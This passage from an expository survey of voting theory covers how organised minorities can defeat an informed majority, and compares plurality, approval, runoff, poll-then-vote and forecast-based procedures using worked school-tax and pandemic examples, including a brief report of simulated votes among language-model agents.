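The tolerable bloc stays **flat** at 31.25% as Hill's share falls from 68.75% to 62.5%. In the best plan, all of Lake votes for the tax. Signal h is rarer than l overall, so if Hill's residents only followed their signals, the tax would have too small a margin in H. When Hill's share is 68.75%, its residents make up for this by also voting for the tax 9% of the time after l, which narrows the gap in the tax's vote share between the two states. As Lake grows, its additional votes for the tax raise the margin in H, so Hill's residents can follow their signals more closely. There are fewer of them, but each contributes more to the gap, and these two effects cancel exactly.

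When Hill's majority is below 62.5%, Lake casts so many votes for the tax that it would pass in L if Hill's residents simply followed their signals. Hill's residents therefore have to vote against it some of the time even after receiving h. This narrows the gap, and the tolerable bloc falls steeply, by 2.5 points for every point that Hill loses. It is 25% when Hill's majority is 60%.

When Hill's share of the electorate is between about 52.6% and 55.6%, Hill does better if Lake's residents are divided. At 55%, Lake residents who always vote for the tax make up about 24% of the electorate. The other Lake residents, about 21%, vote against it after h and about four fifths of the time after l. The size of this second group and the way it votes both change with Hill's share, so the formula is non-linear. This makes very little practical difference, since the tolerable bloc at 55% is 13.81%, compared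 with 13.75% if the second group always voted against the tax.

When Hill's share is below 52.6%, its residents follow their signals, and Lake's residents split into a larger group that always supports the tax and a smaller one that always opposes it. The groups are unequal because their votes also have to correct for h being the rarer signal. The largest tolerable bloc is a quarter of Hill's share, so it approaches 12.5% as that share approaches 50%.

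For the 70–30 electorate whose plans never settled, the same formulas give a cutoff of 83%. The majority is in the flat part, where the tolerable bloc is one sixth of the electorate. Everyone in Lake votes against the tax, while Hill's residents vote for it at least 95% of the time after h and never after l. The tax then just passes in H and gets about a third of the vote in L. To pass it in L, an organiser would have to win over more than half of Lake's voters. If no organiser can do that, the majority has a stable way to get what it wants.

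### Bad plans that also survive

The tolerable bloc concerns the best case, in which at least one stable plan gives the right result. Han also considers the worst case, in which some stable plan gives the wrong result.

If everyone in both districts votes for the tax regardless of their signal, it passes even when the school is going to Lake, and no group of less than half the electorate can defeat it. Han proves that a bad equilibrium exists whenever groups are limited to half the electorate, and that none exists once larger groups can form.

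Hill's residents can avoid the unanimous plan's outcome by voting so that the tax gets more than half the vote in H and less than half in L. Suppose a group of Hill residents making up 55% of the electorate abandons the plan, while the other 45% still vote for the tax. If signals are 80% accurate and the group votes for the tax about 18% of the time after h and never after l, the tax gets 45 + 8 = 53% in H and 45 + 2 = 47% in L. If Hill has 60% of the electorate, this means organising 11 of every 12 Hill residents, and even the smallest sufficient group would need more than five sixths of them.

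With a majority of 60% and signals that are right 80% of the time, the two results together give:

| Largest group that can coordinate | Stable plans |
|---|---|
| Less than 30% of voters | Some good, some bad |
| From 30% to 50% | Only bad |
| More than 50% | None |

When the majority is above the cutoff, for example at 65%, some stable plans are good and others are bad if groups cannot exceed half the electorate. If larger groups can form, all stable plans are good. Han concludes that greater coordination leaves fewer kinds of stable outcome. When the majority is below the cutoff, a moderate amount of coordination looks worst, because Lake's residents can upset every good plan but Hill's residents cannot escape every bad one.

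However, the unanimous plan is an extreme case because its lead is the largest possible. In the block voting that Bhattacharya describes, all of Hill opposes the tax and nearly all of Lake supports it, so if Hill has 60% of the voters and Lake has 40%, the tax gets about 40% in both states. If a group of Hill residents with only 15% of the vote followed their signals instead, the tax would get 52% in H and 43% in L, which would correct the result. So Hill needs a bloc of more than half the electorate to be sure of escaping any bad equilibrium, but may need far fewer people to escape a likely one.

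The results also apply the same limit to both districts, so they do not directly cover cases where the limits differ. If Lake has one large residents' association and Hill has dozens of small ones, Lake might be able to coordinate 30% of the electorate and Hill only 5%. The calculations still show that Lake's limit determines whether a good plan is safe, and that Hill's determines whether its residents can leave a bad one.

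### How far the sizes can be trusted

All these sizes assume a choice between two alternatives in a very large electorate. In a smaller one, a bloc below the limit can still win by chance. For example, with 10,000 voters, a 60% majority, signals that are right 80% of the time and everyone outside the bloc following their signal, a bloc of 28% that always opposes the tax would defeat it in H about 12% of the time. A bloc of 25% would defeat it about 0.2% of the time.

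The voters also have to know how large the two groups are, and this matters much more for some plans than for others. Suppose Hill's residents believe they are 60% of the electorate and prepare for a bloc of 25%. If all of Lake votes for the tax, Hill's residents can vote for it 75% of the time after h and never after l. The tax then gets 76% of the vote in H and 49% in L. But if Hill is actually only 58% of the electorate, the tax gets 50.7% in L and passes there without any bloc. The plan in which everyone follows her signal still works when Hill is 58%, and it withstands any bloc below 24%.

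Evenly divided partisans make the required bloc smaller, just as they did with unlimited coalitions. If partisans are 80% of the electorate and the contingent voters split 60–40 between Hill and Lake, the tolerable bloc is 30% of the contingent voters, or 6% of the electorate. A local organisation is much more likely to be able to direct 6% of voters than 30%.

Han lists the assumption of independent signals among the model's limitations. A misleading report that reaches everyone shrinks a plan's margins in every part of the electorate. In the 60–40 example, if such a report lowered everyone's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the bloc needed to defeat the plan in which everyone follows their own signal would fall from 30% to 5%.

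The model also assumes that groups agree on their plans before they receive signals. Dropping this assumption does not reduce the tolerable bloc size. To withstand a bloc, a plan must already prevent the bloc from defeating the tax in H by always opposing it and from passing the tax in L by always supporting it. A bloc that knows the site knows which of these to try, but it gains no votes. This knowledge helps only a bloc above the tolerable size, which may then win in both states instead of one, as Lake's 30% could against Hill's safest plan.

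Sharing evidence would help Hill's residents even more, and few of them need to do it. In the 60–40 example, suppose a quarter of Hill's residents, with 15% of the vote, compare their signals, identify the site and all vote for the right side, while the other 45% follow their own signals. The right side then gets 15 + 0.8 × 45 = 51% of all votes from Hill alone. Hill therefore wins even if all of Lake votes the other way, whereas without sharing its majority was unsafe against a bloc of 30%.

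Finally, the test considers one departing group at a time. Suppose two associations in Lake each direct 20% of the electorate, and all other voters follow their signals. If one association tells its members to oppose the tax, support for the tax in H falls from 56% to 52%, and it still passes. If both do, support falls to 48% and the tax fails. Neither association can gain by acting alone, so the plan counts as stable against groups of 20%. But each loses almost nothing by urging its members to vote no, and if both do so, even without consulting each other, they defeat the tax.

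## What changes with three or more candidates

With two alternatives, an organised bloc usually needs a sizeable share of the vote to overturn what an informed majority would choose. If the ballot has a third alternative, a minority can win without organising, because the majority may split its vote between the other two.

Suppose voters choose among a strict restriction, a mild restriction and the status quo, and the option with the most votes wins (plurality rule). Of every 100 voters, 32 prefer the strict restriction, 28 prefer the mild one and 40 prefer the status quo. The 60 who want some restriction all rank the status quo last. If everyone votes for their favourite, the status quo wins with 40 votes, although it would lose 60–40 in a two-way vote against either restriction.

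*On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt 2007) gives the example of New York's 1970 Senate election. The conservative James Buckley won with 38.8% of the vote, while two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 36.8% and 24.3%. Ottinger would have won if about 8% of Goodell's voters had switched to him. *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira 2008) gives the example of Nicaragua's 2006 election, which Daniel Ortega won with 38% because two right-wing candidates split 55% almost equally.

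### Which tie to imagine

With three alternatives, a voter who imagines that her ballot is pivotal must also estimate which two are most likely to tie for first place. Suppose 32% of voters favor the strict restriction, 28% the mild one, and 40% the status quo. A supporter of the mild restriction knows this and expects everyone else to vote sincerely. With 1,000 voters, the strict restriction is several hundred times as likely as the mild one to tie with the status quo. With 10,000 voters, it is around 10²⁷ times as likely. Unless she cares enormously about the difference between the two restrictions, she should vote for the strict one. If all the mild restriction's supporters reason this way, the strict restriction wins 60–40.

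But suppose the newspapers have called the mild restriction the only serious challenger, and everyone believes them. Supporters of the strict restriction then switch to the mild one, which wins 60–40. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a result that justifies the voters' beliefs about which pairs are in contention. Both of these results are voting equilibria, and both fit Duverger's law, the observation that plurality rule tends to produce two-party competition.

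The status quo can win in equilibrium too. If two of the strict restriction's 32 supporters switch to the mild one, the two restrictions have 30 votes each. Nobody can then tell which is the real challenger, so nobody has a strong reason to switch, and the status quo wins with 40. Myatt finds this equilibrium "somewhat crazy", since it requires a precise number of people to desert the more popular challenger.

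Like the partisans in the two-way elections, the 40 supporters of the status quo cannot add to their votes by uniting. But they can keep the majority unsure which restriction to rally behind, for example by paying for advertisements that make the weaker one look stronger.

### When voters are unsure who is ahead

In these equilibria, everybody knows how popular each alternative is. Myatt drops this assumption. Each voter in his model knows what she wants, but has only private evidence, such as conversations with friends, about what others want. The unknown state of the world is therefore a fact about the electorate rather than the virus.

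To beat the status quo's 40 votes, a restriction needs more than two thirds of the majority's 60. A voter's ballot matters if either the strict or the mild restriction is about to reach that level, and she has to judge which is more likely. If the others vote sincerely, the strict restriction reaches that level when about 67% of the majority prefer it, and the mild one does when only about 33% prefer the strict one. These situations are so different that even modest evidence makes one look much more likely than the other.

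If the others also switch towards whichever restriction they think is ahead, a smaller lead in real support is enough. The two situations are then more alike, so the same evidence is less useful for telling them apart. The more other people vote strategically, therefore, the less reason she has to do so, which Myatt calls negative feedback.

His formulas show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each voter knows the preferences of ten members of the majority, including her own, and that if opinion were evenly divided, about two thirds of the majority would value their favourite restriction less than 2.7 times as highly as the other, measuring both against the status quo. A supporter of the mild restriction estimates that 60% of the majority prefer the strict one. If she expects sincere voting, she thinks her vote is 8.9 times as likely to be decisive for the strict restriction as for the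 mild one, and she switches unless she values the mild one at least 8.9 times as highly. In equilibrium, where real support of 57% is enough to win, the ratio is only 2.3, so many more people in her position stay with their favourite.

In the only equilibrium where all voters follow the same rule and respond to their evidence in the expected direction, they coordinate only partly. In the 32–28–40 electorate, about 40% of the majority would wrongly think that the mild restriction was ahead of the strict one, and some supporters of the strict restriction would switch to the mild one. On balance, the strict restriction would still rise from 32 votes to about 35, but the status quo would win. If each voter knew the preferences of fifty people instead of ten, the strict restriction would get almost 41 votes and win narrowly.

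Evidence that everybody shares has the opposite effect. If a published poll is accurate enough compared with what people know privately, each voter expects the others to follow it, which gives her more reason to follow it too. Myatt shows that the majority can then coordinate completely even though the poll is imperfect. The majority might all vote for the less popular restriction, but they would still defeat the status quo.

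Partial coordination can still decide many contests. Myatt (2004), in a draft of *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, applies the model to the 1997 British general election, in which opponents of the Conservatives had to choose between Labour and the Liberal Democrats. He estimates that the Conservatives may have lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting.

### Approving of both restrictions

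In Myatt's model, voters would not change their preferences if they learned more about the virus. Bouton and Castanheira study a majority whose members disagree only because they have different evidence. In the pandemic example, 60% of voters are contingent. They want the strict restriction if the risk is high and the mild one if it is low, and they prefer either to the status quo. The other 40% are partisans of the status quo. Signals about the risk are right 60% of the time, whether it is high or low.

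If the contingent voters follow their signals under plurality rule, the right restriction gets 36%, the wrong one gets 24% and the status quo wins with 40%. No other plan does better in both states. The right restriction would need two thirds of the contingent vote in each state, and voting on signals that are right only 60% of the time cannot produce that share in both. The contingent voters can beat the status quo by all voting for the strict restriction or all voting for the mild one, and both are equilibria. But then they ignore their evidence and get the wrong restriction in one of the two states.

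Under approval voting, each person may vote for as many alternatives as she likes, and the alternative with the most votes wins. Bouton and Castanheira prove that a large election under this rule has exactly one equilibrium, which produces the informed majority decision. In the example, every contingent voter approves of the restriction her signal favours, and 57% of them also approve of the other restriction. The right restriction gets votes from 49.7% of all voters, the wrong one from 44.5% and the status quo from 40%. If 1,000 people voted this way, the right restriction would win about 99.9% of the time.

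To see why the bad equilibria disappear, suppose that all contingent voters approved of only the strict restriction. A voter who saw l would add the mild one to her ballot, because doing so would not weaken the strict one against the status quo. Under plurality rule, she could vote for the mild restriction only by taking her vote away from the strict one, so she would not switch.

Suppose instead that they all approved of both. Both restrictions would have 60% approval, far ahead of the status quo, so a ballot naming only one could easily decide between them, and each voter would name only the one she thought better. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where a tie between the two restrictions is about as likely as a tie between the right one and the status quo. In the example, both probabilities shrink roughly as exp(−0.0052n), where n is the expected number of voters.

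The number of people who approve of both depends on the size of the minority and the quality of the evidence:

| Partisans for the status quo | Signals right | Contingent voters who approve of both | Right restriction's share | Wrong restriction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% of the time | 57% | 49.7% | 44.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 86% | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| 25% | 60% | 0% | 45% | 30% |

Surprisingly, better evidence leads more people to approve of both restrictions. When signals are accurate, the right restriction is further ahead of the wrong one, so a tie between them is less likely and voters worry relatively more about the status quo winning.

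Approving both restrictions serves the same purpose as abstaining in the swing-voter argument. The voter leaves the choice between the two to others, but her ballot still counts against the status quo.

A two-round election can produce the right result but does not guarantee it. If no alternative gets more than half the votes, the top two go to a second round. In the first example, if contingent voters follow their signals in the first round, the right restriction reaches the second round with 36% and then beats the status quo 60–40. But in other equilibria the whole majority votes for the same restriction in the first round, whatever the evidence. A voter who would prefer the other restriction has almost no chance of getting it into the second round, and by helping the favourite win at once she avoids a small risk that the status quo wins in the second round. Bouton and Castanheira find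 that such equilibria exist when the status quo has as little as 6.7% of the vote.

The problem also arises in majorities that are not divided by evidence. *Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) shows that when voters have fixed preferences of every kind, three-candidate elections with two rounds always have equilibria in which only two candidates receive votes. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019), volunteers facing the problem of a divided majority coordinated at similar levels under two rounds and under plurality.

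### When some of the majority cannot be persuaded

Approval voting loses its guarantee if too many members of the majority prefer the same restriction in every state. Suppose a share s of the electorate always prefers the mild restriction and approves only of it, while the contingent voters approve of both restrictions. The mild restriction gets 60% and the strict one gets 60% minus s. The strict restriction cannot finish ahead of the mild one, and can tie with it only if none of the voters who always prefer the mild one turn out. If s is large enough, a tie between the mild restriction and the status quo is more likely than a tie between the two restrictions, so contingent voters keep approving of both and the mild restriction wins even when the risk is high.

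If the status quo has a share c of the electorate, this bad equilibrium exists when

s > 1 − 2√[c(1 − c)].

The limit is only 2% of the electorate for c = 0.4 but 13% for c = 0.25, so approval voting is safest when the minority is small. Bouton and Castanheira think that few voters would be so stubborn when the minority is large, because the majority would then probably be a single party choosing between two similar candidates. But party factions often have loyal followings larger than 2% of the electorate, so this is hard to take for granted.

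No contingent voter can improve on the bad equilibrium alone, but a group acting together can, as in most of the bad equilibria in two-way elections. Suppose that 3% of the electorate always want the mild restriction, and that the contingent voters, who make up 57% of the electorate, go back to approving of both restrictions with a probability of 57%. When the risk is high, the strict restriction then gets 47.2%, the mild one 45.3% and the status quo 40%. When the risk is low, the mild restriction wins.

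### Deals between organised camps

Organised camps can also avoid splitting the vote under plurality rule. In *Robust Political Equilibria Under Plurality and Runoff Rule*, Messner and Polborn (2005) assume that preferences are fixed and known. Voters who rank the candidates the same way follow a common leader, and the leaders can make deals but cannot enforce them. An outcome is stable if no set of leaders has a profitable deal that they would all keep, and if it survives a small chance that some ballots go uncounted. This is close to coalition-proof equilibrium, except that each camp acts as a unit.

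Suppose supporters of the status quo in the 32–28–40 electorate rank the mild restriction second. The mild restriction is then the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat each rival in a two-way vote. It would beat the strict restriction by 68 to 32 and the status quo by 60 to 40. Either restriction can win a stable victory, but the status quo cannot, because the leaders of the other two camps would agree to back one of the restrictions.

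Suppose the majority has settled on the strict restriction. The status quo's leader could offer the mild camp a deal in which both camps vote for the mild restriction, which would win 68–32. But once the mild camp had moved, the status quo's supporters could go back to their own favourite and win with 40 votes against 32 and 28. The mild camp expects this and refuses the deal, because a minority of 40% is large enough to gain by breaking it.

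With a second round, the same deal holds. If the status quo's supporters broke it, no alternative would get half the votes in the first round, and the status quo would lose to the strict restriction 60–40 in the second. They like that result least, so they keep to the deal and the mild restriction wins. Messner and Polborn prove that in a two-round election with three candidates, a Condorcet winner is always the only stable winner.

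The deal could also hold under plurality rule if the mild camp could split its vote. Nine of its 28 members would vote for the strict restriction, and the other 19 would join the status quo's supporters in voting for the mild one, which would win 59–41. If the status quo's supporters then broke the deal and voted for the status quo, the strict restriction would beat it 41–40. Messner and Polborn consider such coordination unrealistic in most elections, so they treat each camp as a unit. The published version, *Strong and Coalition-Proof Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (Messner and Polborn, 2007), applies the two standard group tests to the same voting rules.

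In the 2005 model, some electorates have no stable outcome under plurality rule, even though one candidate is the Condorcet winner and has the most first-choice support. If the remaining voters unite behind either rival, supporters of the other rival can assemble a larger coalition. As with the school tax, the theory does not predict who wins.

### The smallest group that can change the winner

In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson (2009) ask how few voters could change the result by misreporting their rankings, if all of them prefer the new winner and everyone else votes sincerely. They assume impartial culture, a model in which each voter is equally likely to have any possible ranking, independently of the others. With three candidates, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6.

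Under plurality rule, the smallest such group is about as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up. Its members are supporters of the third candidate who switch to the runner-up. In the model, all candidates have the same expected support, so the lead comes entirely from chance and grows only with the square root of the number of voters, n. With three candidates, the group averages about 0.49√n, or 49 voters out of 10,000 and 490 out of a million. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the average is about 0.85√n.

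Later work makes the role of √n more precise. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows that a group much smaller than √n almost never has any influence, that a group much larger than √n can almost always elect whomever it likes, and that the change between the two is gradual. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) finds that for many voting rules, the chance that some group of at most B voters can manipulate the result is roughly proportional to B/√n until B reaches about √n.

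These groups are much smaller than the blocs of 15% or 30% in the two-way elections, mostly because of the assumption about preferences. In the 32–28–40 electorate, the status quo leads the strict restriction by eight points. With a million voters, changing that result takes just over 80,000 people rather than 490, and the number grows in proportion to the electorate. Even a one-point lead would require about 10,000. Mossel and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every candidate keeps a real chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. Xia allows for many other distributions of preferences, but the result describes the worst case among them, which is also a close race.

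Real voters also share newspapers, parties and neighbourhoods, so their rankings are neither independent nor evenly spread. Pritchard and Wilson acknowledge that impartial culture is unrealistic, and say they chose it because it makes manipulation likely. They add that it is least convincing with many candidates, since it implies that all are about equally popular.

A group that can change the winner isn't necessarily a threat to the majority. In the 32–28–40 electorate, the manipulators would be supporters of the mild restriction who vote for the strict one to defeat the status quo, which 60% of voters rank last. Pritchard and Wilson assume that nobody responds to the manipulators, but a response could change the winner again. If nine of the 28 switched, the strict restriction would lead the status quo 41–40. The status quo's supporters could then vote for the mild restriction, their second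 choice, and it would win 59–41.

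## Whether polls or other procedures protect the majority

Hill's 70% could lose to Lake's 30% only because Hill's residents did not know where the school was going. An ordinary ballot gives them no way to find out, since each resident must vote yes or no on her own weak evidence without seeing anyone else's. A procedure that lets voters pool their evidence before they decide might therefore protect the majority, provided other voters have no reason to mislead it.

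### Talking before the vote

A committee of three might decide on the pandemic restriction by majority, with an even prior and signals that are right 80% of the time. If the members pool their signals, the probability of high risk is 98% after three h signals, 80% after two and 20% after one. If all three want the restriction whenever high risk is more likely than not, they will agree once they have talked, and nobody can gain by lying.

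Suppose that the chair wants the restriction only if the probability of high risk exceeds 90%, while the other two will pass it after two reports of h. If the chair saw h, her report changes the outcome only when the others saw one h and one l. If she reported h then, the committee would pass the restriction at a probability of 80%, which is too low for her, so she reports l whatever she saw. The others know this and ignore her, and the committee loses a third of its evidence.

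Coughlan's (2000) defence of unanimous juries contains a similar condition. As *The Art of Two-Round Voting* summarises it, talking before the vote leads to a good decision when voters have similar preferences. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) found that different voting rules have the same equilibrium outcomes once voters can talk. People who have agreed on a decision can all vote for it, and then no single ballot changes the result under any rule short of unanimity. This holds for bad decisions as well as good ones, and Gerardi and Yariv do not examine which kind voters reach.

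Voters with opposed preferences have no reason to be honest with each other. Suppose Hill's residents believed whatever Lake's residents told them. A Lake resident who saw h would expect the school to go to Hill and want the tax to fail, so she would say she had seen l, while one who saw l would say h. Hill's residents would learn to infer the opposite of each report, and Lake's residents would then do better to tell the truth. The exchange is stable only when Lake's residents' reports are unrelated to what they saw.

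### A poll, then a vote

Talking is impractical in a large electorate, but a poll can do much the same job. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, which appeared in 2025 and in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, Han, Schoenebeck, Tao and Xia study a procedure with two stages. Everyone votes in a poll that decides nothing, officials publish the total, and everyone then votes again under majority rule. The natural way to take part is as follows:

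1. In the poll, contingent voters vote as their signals point, and partisans vote for their own side.
2. When the total comes out, each contingent voter subtracts the votes she expects from partisans and works out from the rest how likely high risk is.
3. In the final vote, she supports the alternative she now prefers, and partisans again support their own side.

If a contingent voter regards the two mistakes as equally bad, she should support the restriction when its total in the poll is at least

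S + {ln[P(L)/P(H)] + C × ln[P(l|L)/P(l|H)]} / ln{P(h|H)P(l|L) / [P(l|H)P(h|L)]},

where S is the number of partisans for the restriction, C is the number of contingent voters, and P(H) and P(L) are the prior probabilities of the two states.

The 101 contingent voters in the week of alarming case counts have a prior of 0.4 for high risk, with P(h|H) = 0.8 and P(h|L) = 0.6. The formula gives a threshold of 71.8, so after a poll they should all vote for the restriction if at least 72 people reported h. The expected number of h reports is about 81 when the risk is high and 61 when it is low, so they choose correctly about 99% of the time in either state. Their best randomised plan for a single vote was right about 93% of the time.

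In this example, the poll also ends the conflict between honesty and pivotal reasoning. All 101 people vote the same way in the final vote, so no single ballot can change the result. A voter can change it only through the poll, when exactly 71 of the other 100 report h. If she also saw h, the probability of high risk is 55%, so she wants the restriction, and an honest report passes it. If she saw l, the probability is 32%, so she wants the restriction to fail, and an honest report defeats it.

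The paper proves two main theorems about large electorates with partisans and one kind of contingent voter, where neither partisan camp has a majority:

- Every set of plans that is an approximate strong equilibrium produces the informed majority decision with probability approaching 1.
- Voting informatively in the poll and sincerely afterwards is such an equilibrium.

The argument for the first theorem resembles the one for a single vote. If the plans often give the wrong result, the contingent voters can agree to reveal their signals in the poll and then vote together. Partisans' answers might hide the difference between the states if they support the restriction more often when the risk is low. Then the contingent voters can also answer against their signals and treat high support for the restriction as a sign that the risk is low.

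A single vote already has the property in the first theorem, so the poll's advantage is in the second. With only contingent voters and signals that lean one way, voters in a single vote who all follow the same plan without randomising have four options: always support the restriction, never support it, follow the signal, or oppose the signal. None of these works in both states. Voters would have to randomise at the right rate or agree on who should ignore her evidence, whereas after a poll they can do what seems best.

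Voters don't have to do the calculation exactly either. In a large electorate, any threshold works if it lies clearly between the totals expected in the two states. Voters could support the restriction whenever it does better in the poll than they expected, which here means at least 69 votes. Differences in how much people mind each mistake also matter little. Someone who minds a needless restriction three times as much as a missing one needs only about one more report of h, whether there are a hundred voters or a million.

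With few voters, a poll can't make up for weak evidence. Han calculates the threshold for the electorate of four supporters, six opponents and ten contingent voters, using these signals and assuming that contingent voters mind a needless restriction three times as much. The contingent voters need 13 votes in the poll, so at least nine of the ten must have seen h. That happens only 38% of the time when the risk is high.

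The guarantee also depends on the group test, because a test of single voters would not rule out everyone ignoring the poll and voting for the restriction. No single voter would gain by doing otherwise. The group test is a little awkward here, because it assumes that groups settle their plans in advance, although they could also make new ones after seeing the poll. The paper leaves a test for that case to later work.

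Han and his co-authors also simulated hiring votes among 40 language-model agents, 50 times per setting, with the same 0.8 and 0.6 signals. When the prompts gave exact probabilities, agents running on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached the informed majority decision in 56% of single votes and 88% of votes after a poll. When the prompts described the probabilities only in words, these rates were 52% and 78%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o stayed between 48% and 52% under both procedures. Both models always reached the informed majority decision when signals were 80% accurate in both states.

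### Asking for forecasts

The procedure in Schoenebeck and Tao's *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* collects the evidence in one step and computes the result, so voters don't have to reason from the evidence themselves. It builds on an idea of Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), who ask people for an answer and a forecast of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

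The idea works because people's forecasts of the share who see h always fall between its two possible values. In the week of alarming case counts, nobody knows whether the share is 80% or 60%, so each person's forecast is a weighted average of the two. Someone who saw h expects 69% of others to have seen it, and someone who saw l expects 65%. The risk is high if the true share is above these forecasts and low if it is below them, even though most people see h in both states.

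Prelec and his colleagues assumed that people have no stake in which answer wins. To deal with voters who do, Schoenebeck and Tao use a two-question form. The first question offers four answers: the voter definitely wants the restriction, definitely opposes it, or has become more or less inclined towards it since receiving her evidence. The last two answers are about the change in her view because a voter whose estimate of high risk has risen from 10% to 30% still prefers the status quo, but her evidence points to high risk and should count that way. In the second question, voters who pick either of these two answers predict what share of voters will say that they definitely want the restriction or have become more inclined towards it.

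The procedure then enters a forecast of 0% for each definite supporter and 100% for each definite opponent, and compares the true share with the median forecast. If either definite supporters or definite opponents are a majority, their side wins. Otherwise, the restriction passes if the true share is above the median.

Suppose 20% of voters are partisans for the restriction, 30% are partisans against it and 50% are contingent, with the same signals and prior as before. Contingent voters forecast 52.5% if they saw l and 54.7% if they saw h, and the median is one of these two numbers. When the risk is high, the true share is 60%, which is above both forecasts, so the restriction passes. When the risk is low, the true share is 50%, which is below both, so it fails. With 1,000 voters, the probability that chance reverses the result is less than 1 in 10,000.

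Partisans cannot do better than answer honestly. A supporter wants as many people as possible to count as favourable and the median forecast to be as low as possible. The procedure already counts her as favourable and enters the lowest possible forecast for her. The reverse holds for an opponent. Other coalitions fail for the same reasons as in an ordinary vote, so honest answers are an approximate strong equilibrium.

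### When the minority wants the opposite

Neither of these papers covers voters with opposed preferences, and forecasts are a poor guide when such voters can lie. Deng and colleagues give an example with the school tax signals, P(h|H) = 0.75 and P(h|L) = 0.5, an even prior, and 84% of voters living in Hill. A Hill resident who saw h expects 35% of people to have seen l. When the school is going to Hill, most of Hill's residents saw h, so the median forecast is 35%. Honest reports of l from Hill amount to 21% of the electorate. If all of Lake's residents also report l, the total rises to 37%, which is above the forecast, so the procedure gives the wrong result, that the school is going to Lake. Hill would have been safe in an ordinary majority vote, because its 84% share is above the cutoff of 83.3% for these signals.

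Their own procedure replaces the forecast with a dividing line that gives the minority as little room as possible to manipulate the result. Each voter reports which district's preferences she has, which signal she saw, and where the line should be. The procedure takes the median of the suggested lines and infers state L if the share of l reports is above that median, and H otherwise. It then chooses what the larger district wants in that state.

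To find the best line, call it t and let α be Hill's share of the electorate. In L, Lake's residents do the most damage by all reporting h, so Hill's own reports of l must exceed the line: α × P(l|L) > t. In H, they do the most damage by all reporting l, so Hill's reports of h must exceed the rest: α × P(h|H) > 1 − t. Adding the two conditions gives

α × [P(l|L) + P(h|H)] > 1, or α > 1 / (1 + D), where D = P(h|H) − P(h|L).

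The line that achieves this is t = P(l|L) / [P(l|L) + P(h|H)]. With the school tax signals, t is 0.5/1.25 = 40%, D is 0.25, and the cutoff is 80%.

A majority vote does slightly worse because its line is fixed at 50%. Hill's residents have to fit their votes to it by having a fifth of those who see h vote against the tax, and this narrows the gap between the two states from 25 points to 20. Moving the line instead keeps the whole gap. The improvement is modest, and it disappears when signals are equally accurate in both states:

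| Signals | Cutoff, majority vote | Cutoff, redesigned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time in both states | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.9, P(h\|L) = 0.4 | 72% | 67% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.75, P(h\|L) = 0.5 | 83.3% | 80% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.8, P(h\|L) = 0.6 | 87.5% | 83.3% |

A poll before an ordinary vote should achieve the same cutoff, although Deng and colleagues do not consider one. Suppose Hill has 82% of the electorate, its residents answer the poll honestly, and they all vote for the tax if more than 60% of people reported h. If the school is going to Hill, at least 61.5% will report h, even if everyone in Lake reports l. If it is going to Lake, at most 59% will, even if everyone in Lake reports h. Hill's residents therefore learn where the school is going whatever Lake does, and they have enough votes to act on it.

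### Why a large minority can defeat any such procedure

Below the cutoff, the conflict itself is the obstacle. Take 600 voters in Hill and 400 in Lake, with signals that are right 80% of the time in both states, so that the cutoff is 62.5%. Lake's residents can all pretend to live in Hill and make up their signals, in one of two ways:

| | Reports of h from Hill | Reports of h from Lake | Total |
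|---|---|---|---|
| School goes to Hill; Lake claims h 5% of the time | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| School goes to Lake; Lake claims h 95% of the time | 120 | 380 | 500 |

In both cases, officials see 1,000 people who all claim to live in Hill, about half of whom claim to have seen h, with the same random variation around 500. Any procedure that uses only the reports must therefore treat the two cases alike, although Hill wants the tax in one and not in the other. Lake gains from claiming h 5% of the time if the procedure tends to reject the tax on these reports, and from claiming h 95% of the time if it tends to pass the tax. Lake cannot do worse in the other state, because honest reports would have produced the outcome Hill wanted in both.

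The trick fails if Hill has 650 voters. Its residents then produce 520 reports of h when the school is going to Hill and 130 when it is going to Lake. Lake's 350 residents can raise the 130 only to 480.

Deng and colleagues turn this into a theorem. At or below the cutoff of 1/(1 + D), no procedure has an approximate strong equilibrium that guarantees the informed majority decision, even in an unlimited electorate. The theorem makes four assumptions:

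- The procedure is anonymous, meaning that it does not matter who submits which report.
- It does not ask how strongly people care about the result.
- Voters report honestly, or at least everyone in the same district follows the same plan.
- Signals are equally accurate in both states.

The last assumption is that signals are equally accurate. In that case majority voting has the same cutoff as the new procedure, so the theorem shows that a simple majority vote is already as good as any procedure of this kind. It does not show that 80% is the best cutoff for the school tax signals, which lean towards h. The same trick still works with those signals in the 70–30 electorate. If Lake's residents claim h a third of the time in one plan and eleven twelfths of the time in the other, 62.5% of all reports are h in both states, with the same random variation.

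A poll doesn't solve the problem either. As long as Hill's residents all follow the same plan, a Lake resident can choose a false signal and act as a Hill resident with that signal would, both in answering the poll and in voting after its total comes out. The poll and the vote then look the same in the two states.

Dropping anonymity would help far more than a better formula. If officials could check addresses, they could count only Hill's reports when inferring the site, and any majority in Hill would be safe. But the officials would then be legally required to ignore some residents' evidence, and few political divisions follow addresses so neatly. Officials might be able to identify landlords and tenants, the two groups in Deng and colleagues' example, but they could not identify people who differ only in their opinions.

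### Obstacles to real use

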